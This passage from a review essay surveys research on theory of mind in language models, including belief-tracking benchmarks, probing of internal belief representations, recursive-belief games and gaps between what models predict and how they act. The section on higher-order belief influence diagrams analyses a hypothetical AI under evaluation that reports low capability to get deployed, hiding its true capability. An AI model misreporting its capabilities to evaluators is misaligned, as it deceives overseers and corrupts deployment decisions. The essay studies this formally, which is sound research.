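| She closes the microwave | Nothing |

According to the record, Karen saw the chips and left them there, and she hasn't yet seen a remote control. If she had wanted the chips, she would probably have taken them, so the remote control is the better answer. Bayesian inverse planning formalises this reasoning. GPT-4o's response described Karen as having left the chips and possibly looking for something else. It still gave the chips as the answer, because nothing she had done was connected with a remote control. Yi and colleagues count this as a reasoning error, since the record was correct.

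In another story, GPT-4o mistakenly listed a kitchen cabinet as a place in the first step, so the program moved a man called David out of the kitchen and into the cabinet. He could then no longer open anything in the kitchen, and the program skipped the rest of his actions. GPT-4o had to answer from a record in which David had never looked inside a cabinet.

To see which part of the system helped, Yi and colleagues also tested GPT-4o with some parts removed.

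| What GPT-4o had to work with | MMToM-QA | MuMA-ToM |
|---|---|---|
| The story, with step-by-step reasoning | 61.4% | 41.8% |
| Its own list of actions, but no record of states | 77.4% | 79.6% |
| The full system, but with rules that GPT-4o wrote | 74.9% | 78.9% |
| The full system | 88.3% | 88.8% |
| People | 82.5% | 93.5% |

The full system also raised the scores of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest model in the study, from 69.4 to 90.9 per cent on MMToM-QA and from 58.6 to 88.6 per cent on MuMA-ToM. The human score of 82.5 per cent is for people who read only the text, as GPT-4o did. People who also watched the video scored 93.0 per cent.

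The FANToM result is harder to interpret. Yi and colleagues report 80.0 per cent for PDDL-Mind, compared with 54.7 for an earlier method and 87.5 for people. But the 80.0 is an average over individual questions, whereas the other two are "All" scores. Yi and colleagues also treat the human figure as an average, but FANToM's own results list it as an "All" score. We therefore can't conclude from this comparison that PDDL-Mind beat the earlier method or came close to people. It did improve on GPT-4o without the program, which averaged 45.3 per cent over individual questions.

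### Is tracking who saw what part of theory of mind?

Yi and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks mostly test parsing (turning a story into a clear list of events) and state tracking (keeping the consequences straight). The MMToM-QA results support this conclusion. GPT-4o alone answered 85.3 per cent of the belief questions correctly, but only 43.5 per cent of the goal questions. With the full system, its score on goals rose to 85.7 per cent. The program never infers goals, so GPT-4o must have been able to make most of these inferences once it had an accurate record.

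More than half of the total improvement on each benchmark came from giving GPT-4o a list of actions it had extracted itself. The list added no new information, although the researchers' fixed set of actions determined its form. GPT-4o could extract the events it needed, but didn't reliably do so while also trying to answer a question about someone's mind. This also fits Sclar and colleagues' finding that the models found questions about plain facts harder than questions about beliefs.

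Yi and colleagues inspected 40 of the full system's remaining errors, 20 from each benchmark. They attributed 13 to parsing or state tracking and 27 to reasoning about beliefs or about what someone would have done in other circumstances. The total error rate was about 12 per cent, so GPT-4o reasoned badly from a correct record on roughly 8 per cent of all questions. Reasoning errors are bound to make up a larger share when a program removes most of the others, so this doesn't contradict their conclusion. But the benchmarks do contain some questions that better parsing and state tracking won't solve.

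Some of those 27 answers may not be clear mistakes. In questions like the one about Karen, where someone closes a container without taking anything, people who read only the text agreed with the answer key just 65 per cent of the time.

A bigger difficulty is deciding what counts as bookkeeping. PDDL-Mind's program records where the chips are and also that Karen has seen them, which is a fact about what she knows. To answer the Sally question, a child has to notice that Sally was away when Ann moved the marble, but the program would supply that fact. Similarly, in Pi and colleagues' tests with transparent containers, GPT-4 improved greatly once the story included the fact that a character had recognised what was inside. Every variant in which Yi and colleagues supplied the state of the world also included what each person had seen, so their experiment can't show how much of the state-tracking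 gain came from following objects and how much from following people's knowledge.

For the agenda's purposes, an agent needs both. Tracking both is easier for PDDL-Mind than for a self-driving car, because a benchmark story states every relevant event and the researchers designed the rules around such stories. They acknowledge that the gains may partly reflect this fit rather than a general improvement in theory of mind. Rules that GPT-4o wrote for itself worked less well but still beat reasoning directly from the story by a wide margin.

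### Beliefs inside the model

Researchers can also look inside a model for something that corresponds to a character's belief. One tool is a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a particular fact from the model's internal activity. Zhu and colleagues found in 2024 that probes could separately decode what a character believes and what is true. They also changed the model's answers by altering the activity that represented beliefs.

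A successful probe shows only that a model's internal activity contains some information. A probe may detect the length of a sentence, for instance, even if the model's answer doesn't depend on it. To show that the model uses the information, researchers have to change or remove the part of the activity that carries it and see whether the answer changes as expected.

Steele, Wen and Han did both in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (July 2026). They gave open models from the Qwen2.5, Mistral and OLMo 2 families pairs of sentences such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." The models had to complete a sentence about what Anna thinks or about what is true. In one Qwen model, a probe at the colour word distinguished words describing a belief from words describing reality with perfect accuracy.

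The researchers then searched the activity at that position for the part that controls the answer. When they copied a small component from one run into another that involved a different colour, the answer changed to the copied colour. A component they had found using only belief questions changed the answers to reality questions 87 to 95 per cent as strongly as a component found specifically for reality questions. So this component stores a colour without marking it as a belief or a fact. The probe had found a real distinction at the colour word, but the model didn't use this component to choose between the two colours.

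Whether the model reports the belief or reality depends on activity at the end of the question. Steele and colleagues copied a component of that activity from a case where the model had read about someone's belief about a different object of a different colour. The model's answer about the cup switched from red to blue. It never switched to the other object's colour, so the component must have carried an instruction to report the belief rather than a particular colour. A separate component carries the instruction to report reality.

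They also removed these components during normal operation. In OLMo 2, removing the belief component cut correct answers about beliefs from 96 per cent to zero, and removing the other cut correct answers about reality from 100 to 2 per cent. Removing a random component of the same size had almost no effect. This is much stronger evidence than a probe can give that the model uses these components.

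Another experiment tested whether models use what a character has seen. In its story, Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only one of them do it. Switching which painter Carol saw changed a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's answer about her belief in 99 per cent of cases. Three models of that size, from different families, solved the task whichever painter came last, while three with about 3 billion parameters did not. Even quite small models can therefore track who saw what in a few short sentences. This makes it more plausible that losing track of events causes many of their failures on long stories.

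In a companion paper, Steele and colleagues report that the same arrangement also separates fact from fiction and the present from the past. This fits Sahin and colleagues' evidence that much of the mechanism involved isn't specific to minds. Steele and colleagues also used very simple sentences and asked only what a character thinks, not what the character will do.

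## Can models reason about what others believe about them?

In most of the stories so far, a character holds a belief about an object. Partners also hold beliefs about the agent they are dealing with, and act on those beliefs. These recursive beliefs are the last of the agenda's four subproblems. Recent language models can often follow several layers of belief when they have time to reason or when the prompt describes how the other side thinks. In most games tested, they do much worse when they must infer a partner's reasoning from its behaviour.

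### Three levels of knowledge

Ana and Ben have lunch together every day at a café, or at the bakery next door if the café is closed. Today the café is closed, and each wants to go wherever the other goes.

1. Each hears separately that the café is closed. Both know it, so it is mutual knowledge of the first order. But Ana doesn't know whether Ben has heard, and he might be waiting outside the café.
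2. A friend privately tells each of them that the other has heard. Now each knows that the other knows, which is the second order. But as far as Ana can tell, Ben may think that she hasn't heard, and may go to the café to find her.
3. Each finds out what the friend told the other. Ana now knows that Ben knows that she knows. One doubt remains, which is whether Ben realises that she knows all this, but few people would change their lunch plans because of it.

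If they had read the sign on the café door together, each seeing the other read it, every further level would hold too, and they would have common knowledge. Many definitions require infinitely many levels, which Dafoe and colleagues thought was probably too strict for people. They suggested that two or three levels might be enough in practice. They also noted that people may need to be only fairly sure at each level, say 90 per cent, and can use shortcuts such as eye contact, which both sides treat as establishing common knowledge.

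### How more knowledge can end cooperation

According to the agenda, recursive reasoning can also undermine cooperation. Suppose two players play three rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma with the same payoffs as before. Each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other gets −1. Each player expects the other to return cooperation unless the other has a reason not to. The outcome then depends on how many levels of mutual knowledge they have about when the game ends.

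| Mutual knowledge that round 3 is the last | What each player concludes | Rounds of cooperation | Total for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | My partner may return my cooperation in the next round | 3 | 3 |
| First order | Nobody can retaliate after round 3, so I should defect then | 2 | 2 |
| Second order | My partner will defect in round 3 whatever I do, so I should defect in round 2 | 1 | 1 |
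| Third order | My partner will defect in round 2 whatever I do, so I should defect in round 1 | 0 | 0 |

At the first order, each player still has a reason to cooperate in round 2. Cooperating should earn 1 in that round, then 2 in round 3 from defecting against a trusting partner. Defecting in round 2 would earn 2 immediately but nothing later, because the partner would retaliate. Each further level removes one more round of cooperation, and none is left once there are as many levels as rounds. Game theorists call this backward induction. Dafoe and colleagues also cite experiments in which people sometimes contributed more to a common fund when they had to decide quickly.

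Language models differ in how they treat a known ending. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, tested the now-old Qwen 2.5 family on a repeated game in which four players choose how much to put into a shared pot. A token in the pot returns 0.4 to each player, so a player always earns more by keeping it. The models contributed more when the game had no fixed end than when it had one, but they didn't cut their contributions in the last round, even when the prompt pointed out that it was the last. Teo also describes a 2026 benchmark by Affonso in which models did switch to defection in the last round. Defecting then requires only the first-order reasoning in the table, so neither result shows models reasoning backwards from the last round to earlier ones.

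### Stories with four or more layers

Hi-ToM (Wu and colleagues, 2023) extends the Sally story to questions such as where Elizabeth thinks Isabella thinks Jacob thinks an object is. Its questions go up to the fourth order, with 15 possible answers each. *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (Street, Siy and colleagues, 2024) compared five language models with adults on a human-written test that went up to the sixth order. GPT-4 matched the adults overall and did better than them at the sixth order.

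Newer models do fairly well on Hi-ToM. In *Mind the Perspective*, Lei, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked models to reason step by step. On fourth-order questions, GPT-5.4 scored 71 per cent, Gemini 3 Flash 84 per cent and Qwen3.5-27B 85 per cent. They then had the models build up the answer one person at a time. For the question about Jacob, the model works out what Elizabeth saw and believes, then what Isabella saw within Elizabeth's version of events, and then what Jacob saw within that. It then looks up where the object is in the last version. With this method, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5 made no errors at any order.

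However, a question with four names may not require four layers of reasoning. Suppose Amy and Ben both see a cake go into the fridge, and Ben leaves before Amy moves it to the cupboard. To say where Amy thinks Ben thinks the cake is, one has to separate the move, which settled Amy's own belief, from the earlier event, which settled what she thinks Ben believes. If Ben had stayed to watch, the move would settle both. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this distinction to define a question's effective order. It shortens the chain of names to the first name, then the first two, and so on, and finds the latest event that settles each version. The effective order is the number of different events found.

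By this measure, only three of Hi-ToM's 120 fourth-order questions have an effective order of four, and 89 have an order of two or less. In 85 per cent of them, the right answer is also the answer to a shorter question or the object's real location. The test by Street et al. has a similar problem. Its levels count the reader and every mental-state verb, so its sixth-order statements contain chains of only three or four people. You et al. estimated that these statements have an average effective order of two, although they used a language model to label the events. GPT-4's success at the sixth order is therefore weak evidence that it could follow six layers.

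The same doubt applies to people. A 2023 study by Wilson and colleagues, cited by You et al., found that people could answer some deeply nested questions by following only part of the chain, and did much worse when the researchers blocked this shortcut. The agenda's claim that people can follow at least seven levels may therefore overstate their ability.

In HOPTOM, a new test by You et al., a question's effective order always equals the number of names in it. The models had to answer in their own words, without extended reasoning.

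| | 1st order | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 92% | 62% | 59% | 33% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 70% | 33% | 43% | 16% | 22% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | 35% | 41% | 17% | 16% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60% | 49% | 33% | 15% | 14% |
| People | 58% | 32% | 58% | 7% | 12% |

These scores understate what the models can do. With extended reasoning, their average rose from about 20 per cent to 61 per cent at the fourth order and 58 per cent at the fifth. Claude Opus 5.5 also improved from 35 to 89 per cent on the narrative questions when it could choose from seven answers, though GPT-6 Sol hardly improved. You and colleagues suggest that the options provide clues and let a model rule out wrong answers. But guessing would score only 14 per cent, so Claude probably understood much more of the stories than its open answers indicated, unless the options gave the answers away.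 The human scores come from 20 people who answered questions on three stories and couldn't reread them, so they partly measure memory.

Models often go wrong by stopping too early in the chain. When two open models got fourth-order questions wrong, 75 per cent of Gemma 4 31B's answers and 50 per cent of Qwen3-32B's were correct for a shorter version of the question. Giving part of the work to an ordinary program helped, as it did with PDDL-Mind. The model recorded who saw each event and who knew that they had seen it, and the program looked up the answer. Together with extended reasoning, this raised the four main models' average to 83 per cent at the fourth order and 86 per cent at the fifth.

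### How many steps ahead do models think?

A model reading these stories only observes, but in a game its opponent is also trying to predict its next move. Economists describe this reasoning in levels. A level 0 player doesn't think about the others, a level 1 player makes the best reply to level 0, and each further level replies to the one below, much like the levels in Off-Belief Learning.

In one common test, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average. If level 0 players average 50, a level 1 player expects this and picks 33, a level 2 player expects 33 and picks 22, and a level 3 player expects 22 and picks 15. Teo reports that people's first guesses cluster around 37, while language models in a 2025 study by Alekseenko and colleagues guessed about 18. The models therefore reasoned further than most people, but that would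 make them worse at playing against people, because the best guess would be about 25, two-thirds of 37.

*CHBench* (2025) estimates a model's depth of reasoning by fitting a mixture of up to four levels to its choices. Such estimates are reliable only if each level leads to a different move, and Zhang and Sarkar (2026) object in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* that earlier studies didn't check this. Suppose two players claim shares of ten items and get nothing if their claims add up to more than ten. If a level-0 player claims six, then a level-1 player claims the other four and a level-2 player claims six again, so someone who claims six could be reasoning two steps ahead or not at all.

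Zhang and Sarkar built four games in which the levels can be told apart, up to level 10 in three of them. In the simplest, each player asks for an amount from 50 to 70 and receives it. A player who asks for exactly 2 less than the opponent gets a bonus of 24, and one who asks for exactly 1 less gets 8. Level 0 asks for 70, level 1 for 68, level 2 for 66, and so on down to 50 at level 10. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen 3.6 27B, Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek v4 Pro, either describing the opponent's level in the prompt or showing 30 of the opponent's past moves. The table gives the lowest and highest scores among the four models. For the second column, the opponent's moves were the least random of the three kinds tested.

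| Game | Told the opponent's level | Shown its past moves |
|---|---|---|
| Requesting an amount | 49–91% | 81–91% |
| Auction in which losers also pay | 54–93% | 10–18% |
| Dividing a sum | 49–88% | 1–3% |
| Five players in a ring | 41–87% | 55–66% |

Sonnet had the lowest score in every game in the first column, mostly because it stopped reasoning one step too early, though its individual steps were usually correct. So when the models knew how deeply their opponent reasoned, they could generally reason one level deeper, even at levels few people reach. But real partners don't announce their level, and in two of the four games the models could rarely choose the right reply from past moves alone.

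DeepSeek chose the right move in 21 per cent of trials where its written reasoning mentioned what the opponent expected DeepSeek to do, compared with 10 per cent of the others. For Sonnet the figures were 40 and 19 per cent, but its reasoning mentioned the opponent's expectations in only 6 per cent of trials. These differences don't prove that thinking about the opponent's expectations improved the models' choices, because the models may have thought about them more often in the easier games.

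### Choosing the same word

In these games, the researchers varied how the opponent reasoned. In *Beyond Sally-Anne*, Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026) instead varied what each player knew about the other. The players in their game, EAST, are two copies of a model that must choose the same word from a list of four without communicating. Each player has a profession, and the prompt states which professions each player knows. In one game, Player 1 is a tailor, Player 2 is a surgeon, and the words are "fabric", "scalpel", "stitches" and "bicycle".

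| Who knows the other's profession? | Reasoning | Expected word |
|---|---|---|
| Both | Only one word suits both a tailor and a surgeon | Stitches |
| Only the tailor | The surgeon has no reason to choose a tailoring word, and knows that the tailor can choose a surgical one | Scalpel |
| Neither | Neither can rely on a word linked to a profession | Bicycle |

The second case most clearly requires recursive beliefs. The tailor has to set "fabric" aside because the surgeon doesn't know who the tailor is. The surgeon has to realise that the tailor knows about the surgeon, and the tailor has to count on the surgeon realising this.

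Each of 14 models played 90 games, one for each combination of ten word lists, the three conditions, and three prompts. One prompt asked for an immediate answer, one asked the model to think step by step, and one told it to consider what each player knew about the other. Players choosing at random would both pick the expected word in one game in 16. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the expected word in nearly every game in the first two conditions, but struggled in the third without the most detailed prompt. Most of the other models succeeded in 20 to 30 per cent of games in the second condition. In the third, most succeeded in 10 to 30 per cent with the detailed prompt and almost none with the others.

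In the second condition, the usual mistake was that Player 1 ignored what Player 2 didn't know. In the third, at least one player usually chose a word from its own profession. Some models described both players' knowledge correctly but still chose the wrong word.

These results show a gap between one leading model and much smaller ones, not a limit on language models in general. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only frontier model tested, and most of the others were open models with 1 to 31 billion parameters. Gemini also had an advantage because it wrote the scenarios. The expected answer in the first condition depends on which word Gemini treated as common to both professions, so Gemini was likely to give that answer when it played. Gemini also graded the models' written reasoning, which affects the analysis of their mistakes but not the scores. Rocca and colleagues didn't test people or pairs of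 different models, and two of the ten scenarios are nearly identical games between a tailor and a surgeon.

The expected answer in the third condition is also debatable. A tailor who knows nothing about the other player can still see from the list that "stitches" goes with both "fabric" and "scalpel", so "stitches" is a reasonable guess. But "bicycle" also stands out as the only word unrelated to the rest. A test with people would show which word they choose.

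### A formal model of mistaken beliefs

In EAST, each player receives accurate information about what the other knows. In practice, players may disagree about what game they are playing. *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) offers a mathematical way to describe such cases. It extends influence diagrams, which use arrows to show how chance events, decisions and payoffs affect one another and what each agent can observe. Ordinary influence diagrams assume that every agent knows the same diagram is correct. The extended version gives each agent its own diagram, which can include the diagrams it attributes to others, and so on.

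Their example is a hypothetical AI system under evaluation, which is highly capable with probability 0.1. The system reports its capability as high or low, and a human then decides whether to deploy it. The system gets 1 if deployed and −1 if not. The human can see the true capability and is testing the system's honesty, so deploying it is worth 1 to the human if the report was true and −5 if it was false. Not deploying is worth 0. But the system believes that the human can't see its capability and that the human wants to avoid deploying anything too capable.

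Foxabbott and colleagues solve the game from the innermost belief outwards.

1. The system thinks that the human expects a truthful report, and will therefore deploy it only if it reports low capability.
2. The system's best reply is always to report low capability.
3. The human knows that the system reasons this way, sees its true capability, and deploys it only if the report is true.

A system with low capability is therefore honest by accident and gets deployed, while a system with high capability hides that capability and is not deployed. On average the system gets 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.8, and the human gets 0.9. If the system had understood what the human knew and wanted, it would always have told the truth, and both would have received 1.

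A Nash equilibrium is less useful here because it allows the system to expect random behaviour from the human in the game it imagines. The step-by-step solution requires every agent to expect sensible behaviour from the others, given what it thinks they believe. Foxabbott and colleagues also prove that their diagrams can represent the same games as an established type of game tree. They build on game theory from the 1960s. They don't cite the agenda, and neither do You and colleagues, Zhang and Sarkar, or Rocca and colleagues.

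So far, Foxabbott and colleagues have used the method only for proofs and this one example. They leave practical uses to future work, such as designing training that gets an AI system to report what it knows. Someone has to specify what each party believes before the method can predict what the parties will do, so it doesn't help an agent find out what a real partner believes about the agent.

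## Do models act on what they know about others?

In EAST, some models correctly described what each player knew and then chose the wrong word, which falls short of the Cooperative AI agenda's definition of understanding. Since 2024, several groups have compared what language models say about others (literal theory of mind) with how they act towards them (functional theory of mind). Most found that the models answered better than they acted. The evidence for this gap is good for models up to about 2025. The gap is harder to measure in newer models, because their main test used tasks chosen for their difficulty and because some models act better than they answer.

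### Prediction error and regret

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that most theory-of-mind benchmarks for language models are broken because they measure only prediction. They propose two measures, both taken over the same *T* rounds of play.

- Literal loss is the distance between what the partner did and what the model predicted. In their experiments, this is the share of moves that the model predicted wrongly.
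- Functional regret is the sum over all rounds of *r\** − *r*, where *r* is the model's reward in a round and *r\** is the reward from the best possible response to that partner.

They also calculate the regret of an imaginary player that always makes the best reply to the model's predictions. This shows how well the model would have done if it had acted on those predictions.

The simplest test is rock-paper-scissors against a partner that plays the same move for 100 rounds. A win earns 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. If the partner always plays rock, the best response is to play paper every time and earn 1 point a round. A player that chooses at random averages 0, so its regret, the gap between its score and the best response's, is 1 point a round.

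Llama-2 70B, a Meta model from 2023, predicted 96.8 per cent of its partner's moves. Replying to a wrong prediction produces a tie or a loss instead of a win, which lowers the score by 1 or 2 points, or 1.5 on average. If the model had always made the best reply to its predictions, it would have scored only about 0.05 points a round (0.032 × 1.5) below the maximum. Its actual shortfall, or regret, was 0.97 points a round, about the same as for random play.

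| Player | Moves predicted correctly | Regret if it had used its predictions | Actual regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple table-based program | 97.4% | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Llama-2 70B | 96.8% | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Llama-2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 96.7% | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled version | 63.7% | 0.54 | 0.07 |

The program in the first row predicts its partner's moves by counting past ones, much like fictitious play, and estimates the payoffs of its own moves from experience. It loses far less than the Llama and Mixtral models, even though it starts without any information about the payoffs.

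The Nash equilibrium in rock, paper, scissors is to choose among the three moves at random with equal probability, which no opponent can exploit. This makes sense against a clever opponent, but it is a poor way to play against someone who has chosen rock fifty times in a row. Riemer and colleagues accept that equilibrium play is best in a closed system of AI agents, but point out that language models mostly deal with people and other programs that play imperfectly.

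The result for Llama-2 70B is weaker evidence of a gap between prediction and action than it looks, because this is the base version of the model, which Meta trained only to continue text. Such a model is good at predicting "rock" after a long run of rocks, but nothing in its training rewarded winning. The chat version predicted slightly worse and seems to have played slightly better. Mixtral 8x7B Instruct is better evidence of a gap, because its developers had trained it to follow instructions and it still lost ten times as much as it would have by acting on its predictions.

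Another experiment suggests that part of the problem has little to do with modelling others. Riemer and colleagues told Llama-3 70B Instruct what its partner's next move would be. It still lost 0.24 points a round at rock-paper-scissors, or 0.15 when the prompt stressed maximising reward. With the reward-maximising prompt, it lost 0.77 points a round in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but only about 0.2 when the researchers removed either the record of past rounds or the payoffs. They conclude that the model struggled to reason over a long prompt. In the agenda's terms, this is still a failure to take the partner into account, but a better opponent model wouldn't fix it.

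### A model that played better than it predicted

The last row of the table shows the opposite pattern for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a smaller model trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. It lost only 0.07 points a round, slightly less than the table-based program, but correctly predicted just 63.7 per cent of its partner's moves. If it had acted on those predictions, it would have lost 0.54 points a round.

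Riemer and colleagues call this puzzling, and suggest that training models to reason may weaken their ability to predict. Alternatively, the model may not have needed a prediction, since a player can notice that paper keeps winning without asking what its partner will do next. This still fits the agenda's definition, which includes implicit predictions. If that is what happened, testing a model with direct questions can underestimate its understanding as well as overestimate it.

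However, the model's success depended on its partner. Riemer and colleagues also paired it with partners that respond to its moves in a tit-for-tat style.

| Game with a tit-for-tat partner | Moves predicted by the model | Model's regret | Table-based program's regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock-paper-scissors | 38.6% | 0.91 | 0.22 |
| Battle of the Sexes | 94.5% | 0.05 | 0.47 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 88.9% | 4.79 | 0.25 |

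The model did very well in the Battle of the Sexes, where both players want to make the same choice but disagree about which. It did very badly in the Prisoner's Dilemma, although it predicted most of its partner's moves. (The payoffs are larger in this game, so the model's regret isn't comparable with the figures for rock-paper-scissors.) The model may have replied to each predicted move as if its own choice had no effect on the partner's later moves, as naive learners do.

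The choice of partners also determines what a test can reveal. Riemer and colleagues suggest checking this in advance by taking the best response to one partner and calculating its average regret with a partner drawn at random. In rock-paper-scissors with three partners who each always play a different move, the best response to rock is paper, which has a regret of 0 against rock, 1 against paper and 2 against scissors, for an average of 1. If the average is close to 0, one strategy works well with every partner and the game can't show whether a player has adapted to its partner. Many of the kitchen games used to test coordination with strangers have this weakness.

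### From a belief to what follows from it

A model can also lose track of another person's mind between one question and the next. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, wrote 1,147 two-sentence stories with the help of language models and kept only those that three human annotators all judged valid. In one, a can of Pringles has mouldy chips in it, and Mary picks up the can in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. Each story comes with three questions:

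- Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould?
- Will she pay for the chips or report the mould?
- Mary paid for the chips. Was that reasonable?

Someone who realises that Mary can't see into the can should get all three questions right. Guessing would score 50 per cent on each. The table shows some of the scores, including those that Gu and colleagues added later for newer models.

| Model | Awareness | Behaviour | Judgement |
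|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| o1 | 98.6% | 58.8% | 32.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

A score of 15 per cent on a yes-or-no question can't come from guessing. GPT-4o usually judged Mary by what the reader knows, even though it could say that Mary didn't know it. In another story, a neighbour sees Emily carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o predicted that the neighbour would keep a safe distance and call animal control. When asked to think step by step, it reasoned about what the neighbour would do "upon knowing or suspecting" that there was a snake, and gave the same wrong answer.

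Gu and colleagues call the behaviour and judgement questions "applied" theory of mind, but all three questions test literal theory of mind, because the model only answers questions about Mary and has nothing at stake. The gap they found is therefore within literal theory of mind. A high score on belief questions is then even less informative, since it doesn't guarantee that the model can predict what the person will do, let alone respond well to it.

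Models scored much higher when reminded of their own answer to the awareness question. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 67 to 97 per cent on behaviour and from 25 to 84 per cent on judgement. GPT-4o's rose from 50 to 83 per cent on behaviour, but only from 15 to 42 per cent on judgement. A general instruction to consider everyone's mental state made little difference. The models could often work out what followed from Mary's ignorance, but they tended not to consider it unless the prompt specifically reminded them of it.

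The judgement scores are weaker evidence than the behaviour scores because "reasonable" is ambiguous. A model could call buying mouldy food unreasonable because the outcome is bad, even if the buyer couldn't have known about the mould. The behaviour question avoids this ambiguity, and newer reasoning models did not do steadily better on it. GPT-5, for example, scored 20 points below o1-preview, which is about a year older.

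### What does the eavesdropper know?

Misjudging Mary in the SimpleToM stories has no consequences for a model, but in a game its mistakes hurt its results. *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* (Lupu, Willi and Foerster, 2025) adapts a board game for three players. Alice and Bob share four secret keywords, such as "star", "jazz", "thunder" and "plane", numbered one to four. In each round, Alice receives a code of three different digits and gives a public hint for each digit. Bob and an eavesdropper, Eve, both try to guess the code, and then everyone sees it.

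Alice and Bob lose if Bob guesses wrongly twice or Eve guesses correctly twice, and they win if they survive eight rounds. Alice's hints must be clear to Bob, who knows the keywords, but obscure to Eve, who doesn't. Eve's job gets easier as the hints accumulate. If the past hints for the third digit are "lightning" and "Zeus", she can guess that its keyword has something to do with storms. Alice and Bob share a goal that conflicts with Eve's, so Alice has to consider how both Bob and Eve will interpret each hint.

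The researchers recorded ten games in which pairs of people played Alice and Bob against Llama 3.1 70B as Eve, and the people won 40 per cent. They then replayed the recorded hints with a language model in Bob's place. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking won 17 per cent, DeepSeek-R1 7 per cent and GPT-4o 3 per cent. Ten games is a small sample, and the comparison favours people, because the hints were meant for a human Bob and the recorded Alice couldn't adjust when a model misunderstood her. But a model that joins people partway through a conversation faces similar disadvantages.

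In a separate experiment, Lupu and colleagues asked the model playing Alice to predict Eve's guess after each set of hints. All but one of the models expected Eve to guess the code correctly in nearly every round, but she did so in about 52 per cent of them. They expected this even in the first round, when Eve has no past hints and can only pick one of 24 codes at random. Stressing in the prompt that Eve did not know the keywords didn't change the result. The exception was Llama 3.1 70B, which was older than the reasoning models in the test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o1.

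If Alice expects Eve to guess the code, she should choose other hints. The models wrongly attributed their own knowledge to Eve, and then didn't act on their prediction that she would guess the code. The experiment therefore tests both literal and functional theory of mind.

Lupu and colleagues also adapted the test in which a child finds pencils in a sweet box. They revealed the keywords to a model playing Eve and asked what she would have guessed beforehand, or what another eavesdropper would have guessed. Most models' answers reflected that neither could have known the real keywords, but no model reproduced its own earlier guess more than 10 per cent of the time. The models answered each prompt separately and couldn't see the earlier guess, and another eavesdropper would not necessarily have guessed the same words, so this result is less serious than it sounds.

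Foerster and Willi had earlier worked on learning-aware agents, so Decrypto comes partly from the same research community as LOLA. Decrypto is also one of the few tests of whether training on theory-of-mind stories helps a model play a game. A version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on ExploreToM's generated stories did no better than the original in either role, and on average did slightly worse.

### Household tasks with private information

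*EnactToM* (May 2026) measures action and belief on the same tasks, with newer models. Two to four agents, usually three, work in a simulated house. They all see a description of the general goal, such as preparing the house for an inspection. Each agent also has private instructions, which may specify the cabinet an object belongs in or the rooms the agent can't enter. The agents can send only a few messages, often only to certain partners. They succeed if everything is in the right state at the end. Each agent then answers questions about its partners' knowledge, such as what another agent would report about a particular cabinet.

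Seven models each attempted every task three times. On the hard tasks, no model completed any task in all three attempts, but the models averaged 45 per cent on the belief questions. The designers conclude that models can often report what their partners know but can't reliably use it.

An example from their review of 40 failures supports this. Only Agent A knew the correct cabinet for a picture frame, and it spent 15 turns on its own jobs without sharing this information. Agent B guessed the wrong cabinet and told Agent C to put the frame there. When Agent A finally sent the right cabinet number, Agent C had no messages left and the episode was ending. In another task, an agent twice asked its partner to put a bowl on a counter in a kitchen that the partner couldn't enter. The designers attributed 37 of the 40 failures to coordination problems of this sort, not to mistakes in handling objects.

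However, the headline compares two different measures. It sets success in three runs out of three for actions against the average over single runs for beliefs. If a model completes 5 per cent of its attempts and the attempts are independent, it will complete a given task three times running only once in 8,000 tasks. A score of zero was therefore almost certain once the average was that low. A fairer comparison uses averages for both. Four of the seven models had complete runs:

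| Model | Standard: tasks completed | Standard: belief questions | Hard: tasks completed | Hard: belief questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro | 39.2% | 27.5% | 6.7% | 63.3% |
| Gemini-Flash | 42.5% | 27.5% | 4.2% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 3.3% | 44.2% |
| o3 | 12.5% | 34.2% | 5.0% | 52.5% |

The gap remains large on the hard tasks. On the standard tasks, these four models completed 28 per cent of attempts on average and scored 27 per cent on the belief questions, so there was almost no gap overall. Both Gemini models did better on the tasks than on the belief questions, and only o3 showed the headline pattern of doing better on the belief questions. Missing runs for the other three models (Kimi-K2.5, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-v3.2) were counted as failures, so those models' scores may be too low.

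The way the designers built the tasks helps explain the difference. A coding agent wrote new tasks after studying examples. Current models had failed 80 per cent of the examples used for the standard set and 90 per cent of those used for the hard set. The designers kept a new task only if a target model failed it with private information but completed it when every agent could see everything. The second condition is a strength because it shows that the task was physically possible for a model. But selecting tasks that a model has failed lowers the score for actions, and nothing comparable lowered the score for beliefs.

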